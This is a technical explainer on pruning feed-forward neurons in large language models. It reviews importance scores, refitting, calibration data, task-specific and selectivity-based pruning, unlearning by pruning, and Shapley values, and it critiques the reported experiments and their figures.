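SparseGPT and Wanda score single weights. A comparable score for a whole feed-forward neuron is the expected squared length of the vector it adds to the residual stream:

$$s_j = \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \phi_j(x)\,d_j \rVert^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi_j(x)^2\big]\,\lVert d_j \rVert^2$$

Summing the squared Wanda scores in a neuron's down column and dividing by the number of tokens gives a score for the whole neuron. Unlike a score based on activations alone, this score doesn't depend on how the size of the weights is split between the up row and the down column.

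In the toy layer from the first section, the four neurons have scores of about 0.12, 8.55, 8.17 and 0.58. Neurons 2 and 3, half the layer, account for 96% of the total. *Unlocking Structured Pruning for Reasoning Language Models via Attention-Preserving MLP Trimming* (Lim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar concentration in Qwen3-14B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. The top 38.2% of its neurons accounted for 89.4% of the total score.

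The researchers then pruned the model without any retraining. As calibration data they used 24 of its own solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. They chose the 14 layers, out of 40, that changed the direction of the residual stream least, and kept the top 38.2% of neurons in each. This removed about 22% of all the feed-forward neurons. In another version they trimmed 18 layers in the same way, which removed about 28%. The accuracy of the model, in per cent, was:

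| Benchmark | Original | 22% removed | 28% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 72.2 | 64.4 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2026 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 62.3 | 49.7 | 42.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 93.5 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 80.0 | 77.2 | 74.8 |
| Average | 76.7 | 68.3 | 65.1 |

Accuracy on AIME 2026 was higher after the heavier pruning than after the lighter, but the difference is within the variation between runs. The heavier version used about 20% less memory and processed prompts 1.24 times as fast as the original. These are good results for pruning without retraining, and most rival methods in the study did much worse. But the concentration of the importance score predicted the loss of accuracy poorly. The lighter pruning removed neurons from the low-scoring tail of 14 layers and cut accuracy on the science questions by a fifth, while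 barely reducing accuracy on programming. Other models also lost more accuracy than Qwen3-14B. With the heavier pruning, Magistral-Small's average fell from 70.3% to 45.7%. The study is a preprint and covers three models.

Lim and colleagues also tried other scores on the same 14 layers, with everything else unchanged:

| Score | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output vector only, $\lVert d_j \rVert^2$ | 22.2 | 41.1 | 31.7 |
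| Activation only, $\mathbb{E}[\phi_j^2]$ | 61.1 | 48.1 | 54.6 |
| Variance of activation × $\lVert d_j \rVert^2$ | 60.0 | 49.5 | 54.8 |
| $\mathbb{E}[\phi_j^2]$ × $\lVert d_j \rVert^2$ | 64.4 | 49.7 | 57.1 |

The variance score comes from FLAP, a method that treats a neuron with a constant output as expendable. The weights alone are clearly a bad basis for ranking neurons. The results for the other three scores are too close to tell which is better, because their AIME results had a standard deviation of five to nine points across runs.

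Like Optimal Brain Damage, this score ignores interactions. In the toy layer, the scores of neurons 1 and 4 add up to about 0.7, but removing both changes the layer's output by a squared length of only about 0.3, because they change the first entry of the stream in opposite directions. Lim and colleagues tested whether such effects matter in practice by comparing their ranking with a slower search that included interactions. Both averaged 68.1% on three benchmarks, and the search took about 13 times as long.

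This result seems to contradict Hassibi and Stork because the two studies tested different things. Lim and colleagues never adjusted the surviving weights, and Optimal Brain Surgeon gains most in the two-weight example by adjusting the surviving weight to make up for its removed twin. They also report an almost perfect rank correlation between the summed scores and the measured changes in layer output. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy comparison because the correlation covers removals of different sizes from different layers, and removing more neurons usually changes the output more, whichever score one uses.

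### Refitting what remains

*Prune, Update and Trim* does adjust the survivors. It scores each neuron by the squared length of its activations on calibration text, and removes the lowest-scoring ones. It then uses least squares to find new output vectors for the neurons that remain. Let $X$ hold the original activations, with one row per token and one column per neuron, let $X_P$ hold only the columns of the surviving neurons, and let the rows of $W$ be the output vectors. The new output vectors are the rows of

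$$\hat{W}_P = (X_P^\top X_P)^{-1} X_P^\top X W$$

This choice brings the pruned layer's output as close as possible to the original on the calibration text. In the two-weight example, both columns of $X$ contain only ones, and the formula sets the surviving weight to 2. Refitting recovers a removed neuron's whole contribution on that text if its activations are a weighted sum of the surviving neurons' activations, and none of it if they are unrelated. The method works through the layers in order, so each layer's refit accounts for the changes that pruning has already made to its inputs.

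At a pruning ratio of 50%, this method raised the perplexity of Qwen3-14B on Wikipedia text from 8.6 to 18.2, compared with 23.5 for 2SSP, an earlier method without refitting. The perplexity of Qwen3-32B rose from 7.6 to 15.2 with the new method and to 19.4 with 2SSP. On Llama-3.1-8B, however, 2SSP did better, with a perplexity of 34.8 compared with 39.3. Refitting may not account for all of the gain on the Qwen models, because the new method also prunes layers in sequence and removes single attention heads, while 2SSP removes whole attention layers. At a ratio of 90%, both methods made Qwen3-14B unusable, with a perplexity of about 1,300 for the new method and 5,300 for 2SSP.

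### One threshold or many

Importance scores rank neurons but don't determine how many to remove. Hassibi and Stork kept deleting weights as long as the smallest predicted rise in error was much smaller than the error itself. People who choose a pruning ratio instead still have to decide whether to apply it to each layer separately or to the whole network.

Optimal Brain Damage and the Taylor scores estimate how much pruning would change the loss, so in principle their scores are comparable across layers. Wanda and the squared length of a neuron's output measure a change within one layer, and equal changes in different layers can have very different consequences. This is one reason to rank neurons within each layer. *A Systematic Study of Compression Ordering for Large Language Models* ranks them this way, after dividing each score by the largest in its layer. Wanda can also compare weights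 within much smaller groups, keeping the two highest-scoring weights in every four.

Some layers may tolerate more pruning than others. Yu and colleagues let each layer's pruning ratio vary between 0.5 and 1.5 times the target, and pruned more from layers that changed the direction of the residual stream less. Compared with pruning the same share from every layer, this raised the average accuracy of a pruned LLaMA-2-7B by 1.3 percentage points at a ratio of 30% and by 1.4 at 40%. Setting the ratios by a Taylor-based measure of sensitivity did worse, by about one point on LLaMA-2-7B and nine on LLaMA-2-13B, so estimating the effect on loss is not necessarily a better way to divide the pruning between layers.

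Lim and colleagues removed the same total number of neurons from Qwen3-14B in two ways, either from 14 selected layers or evenly across all 40. Pruning only the selected layers gave higher accuracy on AIME 2025 (64.4% versus 50.0%), but pruning evenly gave higher accuracy on GPQA-Diamond (53.5% versus 49.7%). The best way to distribute the removals may depend on the task.

### Thresholds that change during use

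Some methods leave the network intact and choose which neurons to skip as the model generates text. TEAL, for example, sets its thresholds in advance using ordinary web text, then skips every activation below them. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (Kim, Takashiro and colleagues, 2026, preprint) shows that this can fail when a server processes several requests in a batch, which is the usual way to use the hardware efficiently.

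To save time on a batch, the server has to skip the same neurons for every request, so it must first combine each neuron's activations into one number. TEAL takes the average. Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and a neuron has activations of 4, 0, 0 and 0 on four requests. The average is 1, so the server skips the neuron for all four requests, even though its activation on the first is well above the threshold. More generally, averages are distributed differently from single activations, so a threshold that removes half of the single activations may remove a quite different share of the averages.

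Kim and colleagues replace the threshold with a fixed number of neurons, so a shift in the general level of the scores does not change how many remain. They divide each activation by the overall size of the layer's activations on that token, combine these values over recent tokens, and take the highest result among the requests in the batch. The model then runs with the top-scoring half of the neurons, and the selection is updated every 20 tokens. They chose this interval because important neurons typically became active again after 21 to 23 tokens. They also store each neuron's highest score so far, so that a neuron that has been inactive for a while can stay in the selection. Without these stored scores, average accuracy fell from 54.0% to 45.3%.

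They tested the methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another reasoning model, with four requests per batch and a target of 50% removal. The average accuracy on five benchmarks was:

| Method | Selection | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | None | 72.7% |
| Kim and colleagues | Top half, renewed every 20 tokens | 54.0% |
| Wanda | Fixed in advance, two weights in every four | 23.8% |
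| TEAL | Threshold fixed in advance | 14.3% |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new method, which runs the full network for part of each 20-token cycle and prunes only the feed-forward layers, so it removes less than 50% overall. A cleaner test replaced only the fixed number with a threshold set in advance, and accuracy fell to 3.2% or less on every benchmark.

Thresholds set in advance still work well under milder conditions. On competition mathematics problems, again with four requests per batch, TEAL solved 90.8% at a target of 40%, close to the full model's 91.8%. At a target of 50%, it solved only 11.2%. TEAL was also more accurate than the new method when the model handled one request at a time.

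### Calibration data and the ranking

Except for magnitude, the language-model scores described here depend on the text used to compute them. If two weights are equal in size, but the first has large inputs in encyclopedia articles and the second has large inputs in customer reviews, Wanda will delete the second after calibration on articles and the first after calibration on reviews.

Ding and colleagues tested pruned models on 24 datasets covering sentiment, question answering, semantic similarity, and logical reasoning. They pruned with SparseGPT, Wanda and a related method, RIA, using nine calibration sets, including web text, Wikipedia and several of the test tasks. The choice of calibration set had a large effect, and sentiment classification suffered especially badly. They report that accuracy on Yelp reviews fell from 77.42% to 55.08% for a version of OPT with about 7 billion weights,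 pruned with Wanda. The context suggests that both numbers are for pruned models with different calibration sets, although this is not clear from the preprint. Since the task is to label a review positive or negative, 55% is close to guessing.

To explain the losses, the researchers looked for neurons that respond strongly to words that matter for sentiment, and compared their activations before and after pruning. In Llama-2-7B, one neuron's activation on the word "badly" fell from 0.2112 to 0.0084 after Wanda removed half the weights, using web text as calibration data. This is weak evidence that pruning damaged the model's handling of sentiment, because the method picks neurons whose activations are high in the original model, and almost any change to the network would tend to lower them. A stronger test would restore the lost activation in the pruned model and check whether its answers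 improve.

The reasoning study gives a clearer measurement, because the researchers changed only the calibration data and kept the pruning ratio and the number of trimmed layers the same. These are the results for Qwen3-14B with 22% of its feed-forward neurons removed:

| Calibration data | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text | 0.0% | 20.0% |
| AIME 2024 problems without solutions | 22.2% | 38.2% |
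| AIME 2024 problems with the model's own solutions | 64.4% | 49.7% |

The Wikipedia sample had as many tokens as the sample with solutions, so its length can't explain the collapse. The new data changed both the choice of layers and the ranking of neurons, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The best calibration data contained only mathematics but also gave the best result on the science questions. This is probably because the data and the science test both involve long written reasoning, which Wikipedia lacks.

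When a model's future use is unknown, there may be no ideal calibration text. Function-Aware Neuron Grouping, a method by Yu and colleagues, is designed to make better use of an ordinary sample. In each layer, it sorts the calibration tokens into seven clusters by the layer's input vectors and uses the Taylor score to assign an equal number of neurons to each cluster. It then prunes each cluster's group of neurons separately, giving more weight to tokens from that cluster and similar ones. A neuron that matters for only one kind of text is therefore compared mainly with neurons that handle the same kind. The method also protects an eighth group, made up of neurons that score highly on many clusters.

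The researchers combined this with OBC, a pruning method that also adjusts the surviving weights. At a pruning ratio of 30%, with Wikipedia text as calibration data, LLaMA-2-7B's average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 57.9% to 59.8%, compared with 66.7% for the unpruned model. Most of the gain came from varying the ratio from layer to layer, which has little to do with calibration data. Protecting the shared group added about half a point. Pruning by group added 0.2 points at 30% and 0.6 at 40%.

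Changing the calibration data worked about as well as grouping neurons. OBC with varying ratios reached 60.4% at a ratio of 30% without grouping when it was calibrated on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and answers. Its perplexity was worse, at 10.2 against 7.2 for the grouping method, but the grouping method had an advantage because it was calibrated on text from the same Wikipedia collection as the perplexity test. If the pruned model's task is known, choosing calibration data that resemble it is the simpler option. Some methods for single tasks go further and compare each neuron's score on the task with its score on other text.

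## Pruning models for mathematics, code and other single tasks

A model that only solves mathematics problems may not need the neurons it would use for conversation. In the preprint *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam and colleagues looked for such neurons in a mathematics model and a programming model from the Qwen2.5 family, each in versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. They compared each neuron's activity on the model's own task with its activity on other text, and removed those that were more active on the other text. They take the results as evidence that these models contain task-specific neurons, but the experiments do not support so strong a conclusion.

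### A score for selectivity

Siam and colleagues took 800 prompts from each of their datasets. The target prompts were school word problems from GSM8K for the mathematics models and requests for Python programs for the programming models. The distractor prompts for both were questions about short passages and everyday conversations. The researchers left code out of the mathematics distractors, and mathematics out of the code distractors, because earlier work suggests that the two skills overlap.

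For each prompt, they averaged the absolute value of every neuron's activation over the tokens. The selectivity score of neuron $j$ is

$$S_j = \frac{\mu_{\text{target},j} - \mu_{\text{distractor},j}}{\sigma_j + 10^{-6}}$$

The two $\mu$ values are the neuron's averages over target and distractor prompts, and $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation over all the prompts. A neuron that averages 0.9 on mathematics and 0.3 on the distractors, with a standard deviation of 0.4, scores 1.5. If the averages were swapped, it would score −1.5 and be among the first neurons pruned.

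Because of the division by $\sigma_j$, doubling all of a neuron's activations leaves its score unchanged. The score also doesn't depend on the length of the neuron's output vector, so it doesn't measure how much the neuron writes to the residual stream.

Layer widths had to stay multiples of 128, which suit graphics processors, so the actual pruning ratios differ slightly from the nominal ones. Each layer of the 7B models has 18,944 neurons, or 148 blocks of 128. A nominal ratio of 20% meant removing 30 blocks, or 3,840 neurons, which is 20.27%.

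They recorded activations only while the models read the prompts. This may have made the ranking worse, since some neurons probably matter mainly while a model writes its solution. Lim and colleagues got much better results when their calibration data included the model's own solutions.

### Accuracy, repetition and recovery

The mathematics models took the GSM8K test, which has about 1,300 problems, and the programming models took HumanEval, which has 164. Their accuracy, in per cent, was:

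| Pruning ratio | Maths 7B | Maths 1.5B | Code 7B | Code 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.47 | 84.00 | 85.37 | 62.80 |
| 5% | 93.25 | 82.49 | 81.71 | 47.56 |
| 10% | 92.19 | 82.11 | 79.27 | 45.12 |
| 15% | 89.16 | 76.50 | 74.39 | 38.41 |
| 20% | 85.67 | 68.92 | 65.85 | 32.93 |
| 25% | 82.87 | 63.00 | 59.76 | 21.95 |
| 30% | 68.69 | 47.38 | 51.22 | 19.51 |
| 35% | 57.85 | 22.37 | 43.29 | 6.71 |

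The researchers place a "robustness threshold" at 15–20% pruning, beyond which accuracy falls faster, but the table doesn't show one threshold for all four models. The large mathematics model lost 11.6 points over the first 25% of pruning and then 14.2 points in the next step, while the small programming model lost 15.2 points at the first step. The larger models held up better. At 35% pruning, the large mathematics model had lost 39% of its original accuracy and the small mathematics model had lost 73%.

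Selective pruning also beat random pruning in every model and at every ratio, for both random selections the researchers tried, so the score carries some information about which neurons a model can lose.

Many pruned models could no longer stop writing, a kind of damage that accuracy doesn't measure. They repeated the same symbols or phrases until they reached a limit of 1,024 tokens. At a pruning ratio of 30%, the large mathematics model still solved 68.69% of the problems but fell into a loop on 99.7% of them. In most cases it wrote a complete solution first and then failed to produce the token that ends an answer. Stopping the model as soon as it has written its final answer fixes these cases, but not those where the loop starts before the model reaches an answer, which happened more often as pruning got heavier.

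At 30% pruning, the large models used 11.06 GB of memory instead of 14.26 GB and produced 40.9 tokens per second instead of 35.8, with one request at a time. This 14% gain in speed helps little if loops make almost every answer run to the limit. Pruning 10% is safer for the mathematics model. It reduced memory use by 8% and increased speed by 7%, while the model lost 2.3 points and looped on 2.4% of problems.

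Recovery finetuning repaired much of the damage. Siam and colleagues used LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing ones, and passed twice over about 7,000 training examples. At a pruning ratio of 35%, the results in per cent were:

| Model | Accuracy before finetuning | Accuracy after | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths 7B | 57.85 | 73.84 | 99.55 | 18.12 |
| Maths 1.5B | 22.37 | 51.25 | 58.53 | 10.54 |
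| Code 7B | 43.29 | 68.29 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Code 1.5B | 6.71 | 31.10 | 92.0 | 1.5 |

The mathematics models were finetuned on GSM8K's own training problems, so they may have recovered less on other kinds of mathematics. But the finetuning probably repaired damage from pruning as well as preparing the models for the test, because it left the large model's accuracy almost unchanged at a pruning ratio of 5%, where there was little damage to repair (93.25% before finetuning, 93.10% after).

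### Removing the most selective neurons

The researchers also removed the highest-scoring neurons to test whether the models depended on them. Removing the top 5% brought the models close to failure, and removing the top 10% reduced accuracy to almost zero and made much of the output incoherent. Ten per cent of the large model's neurons is 53,760, so this collapse is different from the one caused by removing a handful of neurons in some models.

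The opposite happened on passage questions and conversation, where selective pruning changed the models' answers the most and reverse pruning changed them relatively little. This is the study's best evidence for specialised neurons, because damage to the models' general ability to produce text should have affected both kinds of task.

However, Siam and colleagues measured performance on the distractor tasks by how closely the pruned model's answers resembled the original model's. They used two automatic measures of similarity in meaning, one for passage questions and one for dialogue. An answer with the wrong date can score as very similar to one with the right date, and a correct answer that is worded differently can lose marks. The result suggests that the reverse-pruned models could still hold a conversation much as before, but it doesn't show how many questions they answered correctly.

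The researchers acknowledge a flaw in the score. If two neurons have equal standard deviations, one that averages 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on the distractors gets the same score as one that averages 0.1 and 0.4, although the first is five times as active on mathematics. As the pruning ratio rises, the method removes more neurons like the first, which may explain part of the loss of accuracy.

This flaw also weakens the argument from reverse pruning. The highest-scoring neurons may tend to be very active on mathematics, and a model might fail after losing any large group of neurons that are active on the task. The test lacks a control that removes neurons as active on mathematics as the highest-scoring ones, but equally active on conversation. If removing those neurons did as much harm, the collapse would show that the model depends on its active neurons, whether or not they are specialised.

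Even if the neurons are specialised, they may not be specialised for mathematics. Word problems differ from passages and conversations in several ways, including how many digits they contain, so a neuron that responds to any digit would score highly. Comparing mathematics with code, or with tables of sports results, would help narrow down what the neurons respond to.

Each setting also had only one run on one test, and a single HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 points. After finetuning, the small programming model scored higher at a ratio of 15% than at 5%, but only by four problems.

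### Selectivity in image classifiers

An older study of image classifiers found that selectivity was a poor guide to importance. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit preferred one class of picture:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 4 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.6. So does a unit that averages 0.04 and 0.01, so this index also doesn't depend on how active a unit is overall.

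The researchers then set one unit at a time to zero and measured the change in the network's error. In their larger networks, a unit was the whole output of one image filter. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network for small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, removing selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

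The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they removed and measured different things. Morcos and colleagues removed single units, while Siam and colleagues removed thousands at once. Most units have little effect on their own, as *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) points out, and if several units do similar work, each one looks dispensable. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a study that confirmed the result for single units but, when it removed many units together, found signs that selectivity helps.

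The measured effect of removing a unit also depends on the test. Morcos and colleagues measured the error over all classes. If a unit serves only one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, removing it will mostly affect about 0.1% of the test pictures, so the average error will hardly change. Siam and colleagues measured accuracy on the task for which their neurons were selective, where the damage is easiest to see.

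Morcos and colleagues also did not test selectivity for simpler features, which may differ from selectivity for a class. *Selectivity considered harmful* cites an experiment in which removing units that responded strongly to lines at a particular angle hurt accuracy more than removing units with a weaker preference.

These removals cannot show whether a network needs specialised neurons to learn a task. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argues that a trained network learned its weights with every neuron present, so removing one tests only how that particular network performs without it. Leavitt and Morcos avoided this problem by penalising class selectivity during training. In a follow-up study, they found that networks with less selective units were more robust to corrupted images. A language model might likewise depend on specialised neurons after ordinary training,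 even though it could have learned the task without them.

### Removing the ability to write code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used a similar comparison for the opposite purpose. They wanted to delete a capability and keep everything else, as a developer might do with a dangerous skill. For each neuron, they divided its importance on text that the model should forget by its importance on text that it should retain:

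$$\text{score}_j = \frac{I_{\text{forget},j}}{I_{\text{retain},j} + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The researchers tried four measures of importance and mostly used the average absolute activation. They prune the neurons with the highest scores first.

A ratio can separate neurons that a difference treats as equal. If the aim were to forget conversation and retain mathematics, the neuron with averages of 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on conversation would score 1.6, and the neuron with 0.1 and 0.4 would score 4. The method would remove the second neuron first, keeping the one that is more active on mathematics. But the ratio doesn't reflect how active a neuron is overall, so a neuron with averages of 0.05 and 0.08 would also score 1.6.

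The main experiment aimed to remove a model's ability to handle program code from GitHub while preserving its performance on the Pile, a large collection of general text from which the researchers had filtered out most of the code. They removed 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time, until none were left after 50 steps. After each step they recalculated all the scores, because other parts of a network can compensate for removed neurons. This worked slightly better than removing the same share of neurons all at once.

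Pruning only partly separated the ability to predict code from the ability to predict general text. In OPT-6.7B, the largest OPT model in the study, pruning that cut next-token accuracy on code by about 80% also cut accuracy on general text by 20%. When accuracy on general text fell by 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. Perplexity on code could rise 64-fold while perplexity on general text doubled. The model clearly relies on some neurons more for one kind of text than for the other, but a language model that has lost a fifth of its general accuracy is badly damaged.

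How well the separation worked depended on the tasks and the model. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text, as one would expect of closely related skills. In an image classifier, the ability to recognise birds was easy to separate from the rest. Larger language models separated better than smaller ones. For four models, Pochinkov and Schoots report the largest gap between the percentage loss on code and the percentage loss on general text:

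| Model | Removing feed-forward neurons | Removing attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

"Attention neurons" are individual entries of the vectors that attention heads compute. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that feed-forward neurons become more specialised under dropout, a training technique that disables random neurons at each step. They had expected the reverse, because dropout should encourage a network to keep spare copies. Pythia was the only one of the four models trained without dropout, but the models also differ in training data and design, so comparing them can't establish whether dropout has this effect.

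The method did better on narrower targets. Removing 0.5% of the feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons from Llama-2-7B lowered the share of toxic comments in its output from 1.5% to 0%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. The model produced few toxic comments to begin with, so the effect is small.

Pochinkov and Schoots hoped that pruning would eradicate a behaviour instead of covering it up, but they didn't test this by retraining the pruned models. They also left open whether the models had lost knowledge of programming or just the ability to handle text formatted as code. Later work gives reason to doubt that pruning eradicates behaviours. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on hundreds of small experiments, covered many unlearning methods, including removing neurons, and found that further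 finetuning usually restored the "forgotten" ability almost at once. *Mechanistic Unlearning* reports that how durable unlearning is depends strongly on how researchers choose the parts of the model to change.

Siam and colleagues finetuned the mathematics models that had lost their least selective neurons, but they report no finetuning after reverse pruning, which removes the most selective ones. If a model that had lost its most selective 10% quickly relearned mathematics, those neurons could hardly have been the only place where it stored the skill.

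### Influential neurons that lower accuracy

In *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models*, Ali and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy by removing some of the neurons that most influenced a model's answers. Siam and colleagues, by contrast, assumed that the neurons most closely associated with a task should be kept. Ali and colleagues reasoned that a model can learn shortcuts from its training data, such as linking a keyword to a particular answer. A neuron that carries such a shortcut can strongly influence the model's answer on a new task and make it wrong.

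They measured influence with integrated gradients, an attribution method that adds up small changes in the output as an input or weight grows from zero to its actual value. If $M$ is the model's score for its preferred next token and $g_j$ is the neuron's gate row, the influence of neuron $j$ on one question is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = g_j \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{g_j} M(\alpha g_j)\, d\alpha = M(g_j) - M(0)$$

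The second equality follows from calculus. Scaling the gate row to zero switches the neuron off, so an exact calculation gives the drop in $M$ from removing that neuron alone. In the toy layer of the first section, with the first entry of the stream as $M$, the four neurons would score 0.35, 0, 2.86 and −0.54, and the method would remove neuron 3 first. Ali and colleagues scored every feed-forward neuron in Llama-3.1-8B in under five seconds per question. Scaling each neuron separately would take longer than that, so they probably scaled many together, which would make the individual scores approximate.

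The researchers averaged these scores over ten questions from a task. They then tried removing the top 5% to 40% of neurons from each layer in turn, and kept the combination of layer and percentage that gave the best accuracy on the same ten questions. The final model lost neurons from only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on the test questions, in per cent, was:

| Task | Original | Random neurons removed | Influential neurons removed |
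|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 75.19 | 75.19 | 82.35 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.54 | 63.54 | 66.78 |
| SST2 (sentiment, two labels) | 88.87 | 88.90 | 92.14 |
| SST5 (sentiment, five labels) | 48.83 | 48.83 | 50.70 |
| XNLI (does one sentence follow from another) | 59.34 | 59.30 | 61.03 |
| Balanced COPA (causes and effects) | 88.80 | 88.80 | 95.20 |

Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B also improved on all six tasks. The gains appeared on separate test questions, although ten questions are very few for choosing among some 250 combinations. In five runs on BoolQ with different sets of ten, accuracy averaged 82.93% with a standard deviation of 0.65 points. The exact percentage also mattered little on BoolQ, where every setting from 10% to 40% gave between 79% and 83% accuracy.

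The comparison with random pruning is less convincing. In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and task, the randomly pruned model's accuracy matched the original's to two decimal places, which would be surprising if it had lost a large part of a layer. A fair comparison would also run the same search over layers and percentages with random neurons, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers did this. The paper also describes the method as working without labels, although choosing the most accurate layer and percentage requires the correct answers to the ten questions.

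The experiment also doesn't identify any shortcut. On yes-or-no questions, for example, a model might answer "yes" too often, and removing neurons that make "yes" more likely would raise its accuracy. To show that a neuron carries a shortcut, one would have to find the cue it responds to, change that cue in the question, and see whether the answer changes.

These gains are compatible with the collapse in the mathematics models. Siam and colleagues removed the top neurons from every layer and tested the models on long worked solutions, where one mistake can make the rest wrong. Ali and colleagues tested short answers and removed neurons from only one layer, which they chose because pruning it improved the results. In many other layers, removing the most influential neurons made their models worse.

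In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) also used integrated gradients, but measured each neuron's effect on the probability of the correct option in a four-way multiple-choice question. Neurons with positive scores are "good" for the task and those with negative scores are "bad", a distinction that Taylor scores lose when they use absolute values. To avoid rewarding lucky guesses, the researchers showed the model each question three times, with the options in a different order each time.

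They then changed 100 neurons at a time, about 0.03% of the feed-forward neurons in Llama-2-7B. They either silenced the neurons or excited them, which meant doubling their activations. The average change in accuracy over four language tasks, relative to the original accuracy, was:

| Change | Llama-2-7B | Baichuan-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence good neurons | −42.1% | −46.0% | −22.8% |
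| Excite bad neurons | −44.6% | −28.9% | −26.0% |
| Excite good neurons | +14.3% | +19.3% | +7.9% |
| Silence bad neurons | +10.8% | +19.3% | +3.7% |

The last row corresponds to pruning. Changing 100 random neurons had almost no effect, so the method does find neurons that matter. Li and colleagues also report that changing a mixture of good and bad neurons works better than changing either kind alone, and see this as a sign that the two kinds interact. But they reported the best of eleven mixtures, which included all good and all bad, so the result could hardly have been worse than changing either kind alone. The study is a preprint, and its models date from 2023.

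Li and colleagues found some neurons that affected all four tasks in the same direction, some that mostly affected one task, and some that helped with one task but harmed another. Deleting a neuron of the last kind could improve a model that does only the harmed task, but damage a model that has to do both.

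## Dividing credit among neurons with Shapley values

Many of the scores in the last two sections assume that every other neuron stays in place. A three-neuron example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a network succeeds at a task only if neuron C and at least one of neurons A and B are present. A and B may be duplicates, or B may become active only when A is missing.

Removing either A or B alone does no harm, because the other can still do the job. Removing C always makes the network fail. If success counts as 1 and failure as 0, testing the neurons one at a time gives A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 1. A pruner with a threshold of 0 then removes both A and B, and the network fails.

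The Shapley value accounts for such combinations. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou used it to divide a network's performance among its neurons.

### Six orders of arrival

To calculate Shapley values, start with no neurons, add them one at a time, and credit each neuron with the change in performance when it arrives. Then average over all possible orders. Three neurons can arrive in six orders:

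| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

C gets the credit whenever A or B arrives before it, which happens in four of the six orders. A gets the credit only when C arrives first and A second.

For a network with a set $N$ of $n$ neurons, let $V(S)$ be its performance when only the neurons in $S$ are working. The Shapley value of neuron $i$ is

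$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{V(S\cup\{i\}) - V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The sum covers every subset of the other neurons. Dividing by the number of subsets of the same size gives each size equal weight. A makes a difference only when added to {C}, which is one of two subsets with a single member, so A's Shapley value is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

The four neurons that Qin and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B are a real example of this. If we consider only these four and count the model as working whenever at least one is present, each has a Shapley value of 1/4.

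### Zero contribution, symmetry and additivity

Ghorbani and Zou wanted the neurons' values to add up to the performance of the whole network. They chose the Shapley value because it is the only division that also has three other properties:

- Zero contribution: a neuron that makes no difference to any subset has a value of 0. A neuron whose weights are all zero is an example.
- Symmetry: two neurons that make the same difference to every subset have the same value, as A and B do.
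- Additivity: if the measure of performance is a sum of two measures, a neuron's value is the sum of its values on each. Hospitals that can't share patient data could each calculate a neuron's value on their own patients and then add up the results.

The neurons' Shapley values add up to the full network's performance minus that of a network with no working neurons. The subtraction hardly matters for a classifier with 1,000 classes, where a guess is right 0.1% of the time. With two classes, a guess is right about half the time, so the values can add up to only about 50 percentage points of accuracy at most.

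### Fair shares and pruning decisions

A pruner needs to know which group of neurons the network can lose together, and a fair division of credit may not identify that group. A and B have the same value by symmetry, so a threshold either keeps both, which leaves a redundant neuron, or removes both, which makes the network fail. Removing A and then recalculating works better. B's value rises from 1/6 to 1/2, because the network now needs both B and C. But recalculating also fixes the simpler test, since B's single-removal score rises from 0 to 1 once A is gone.

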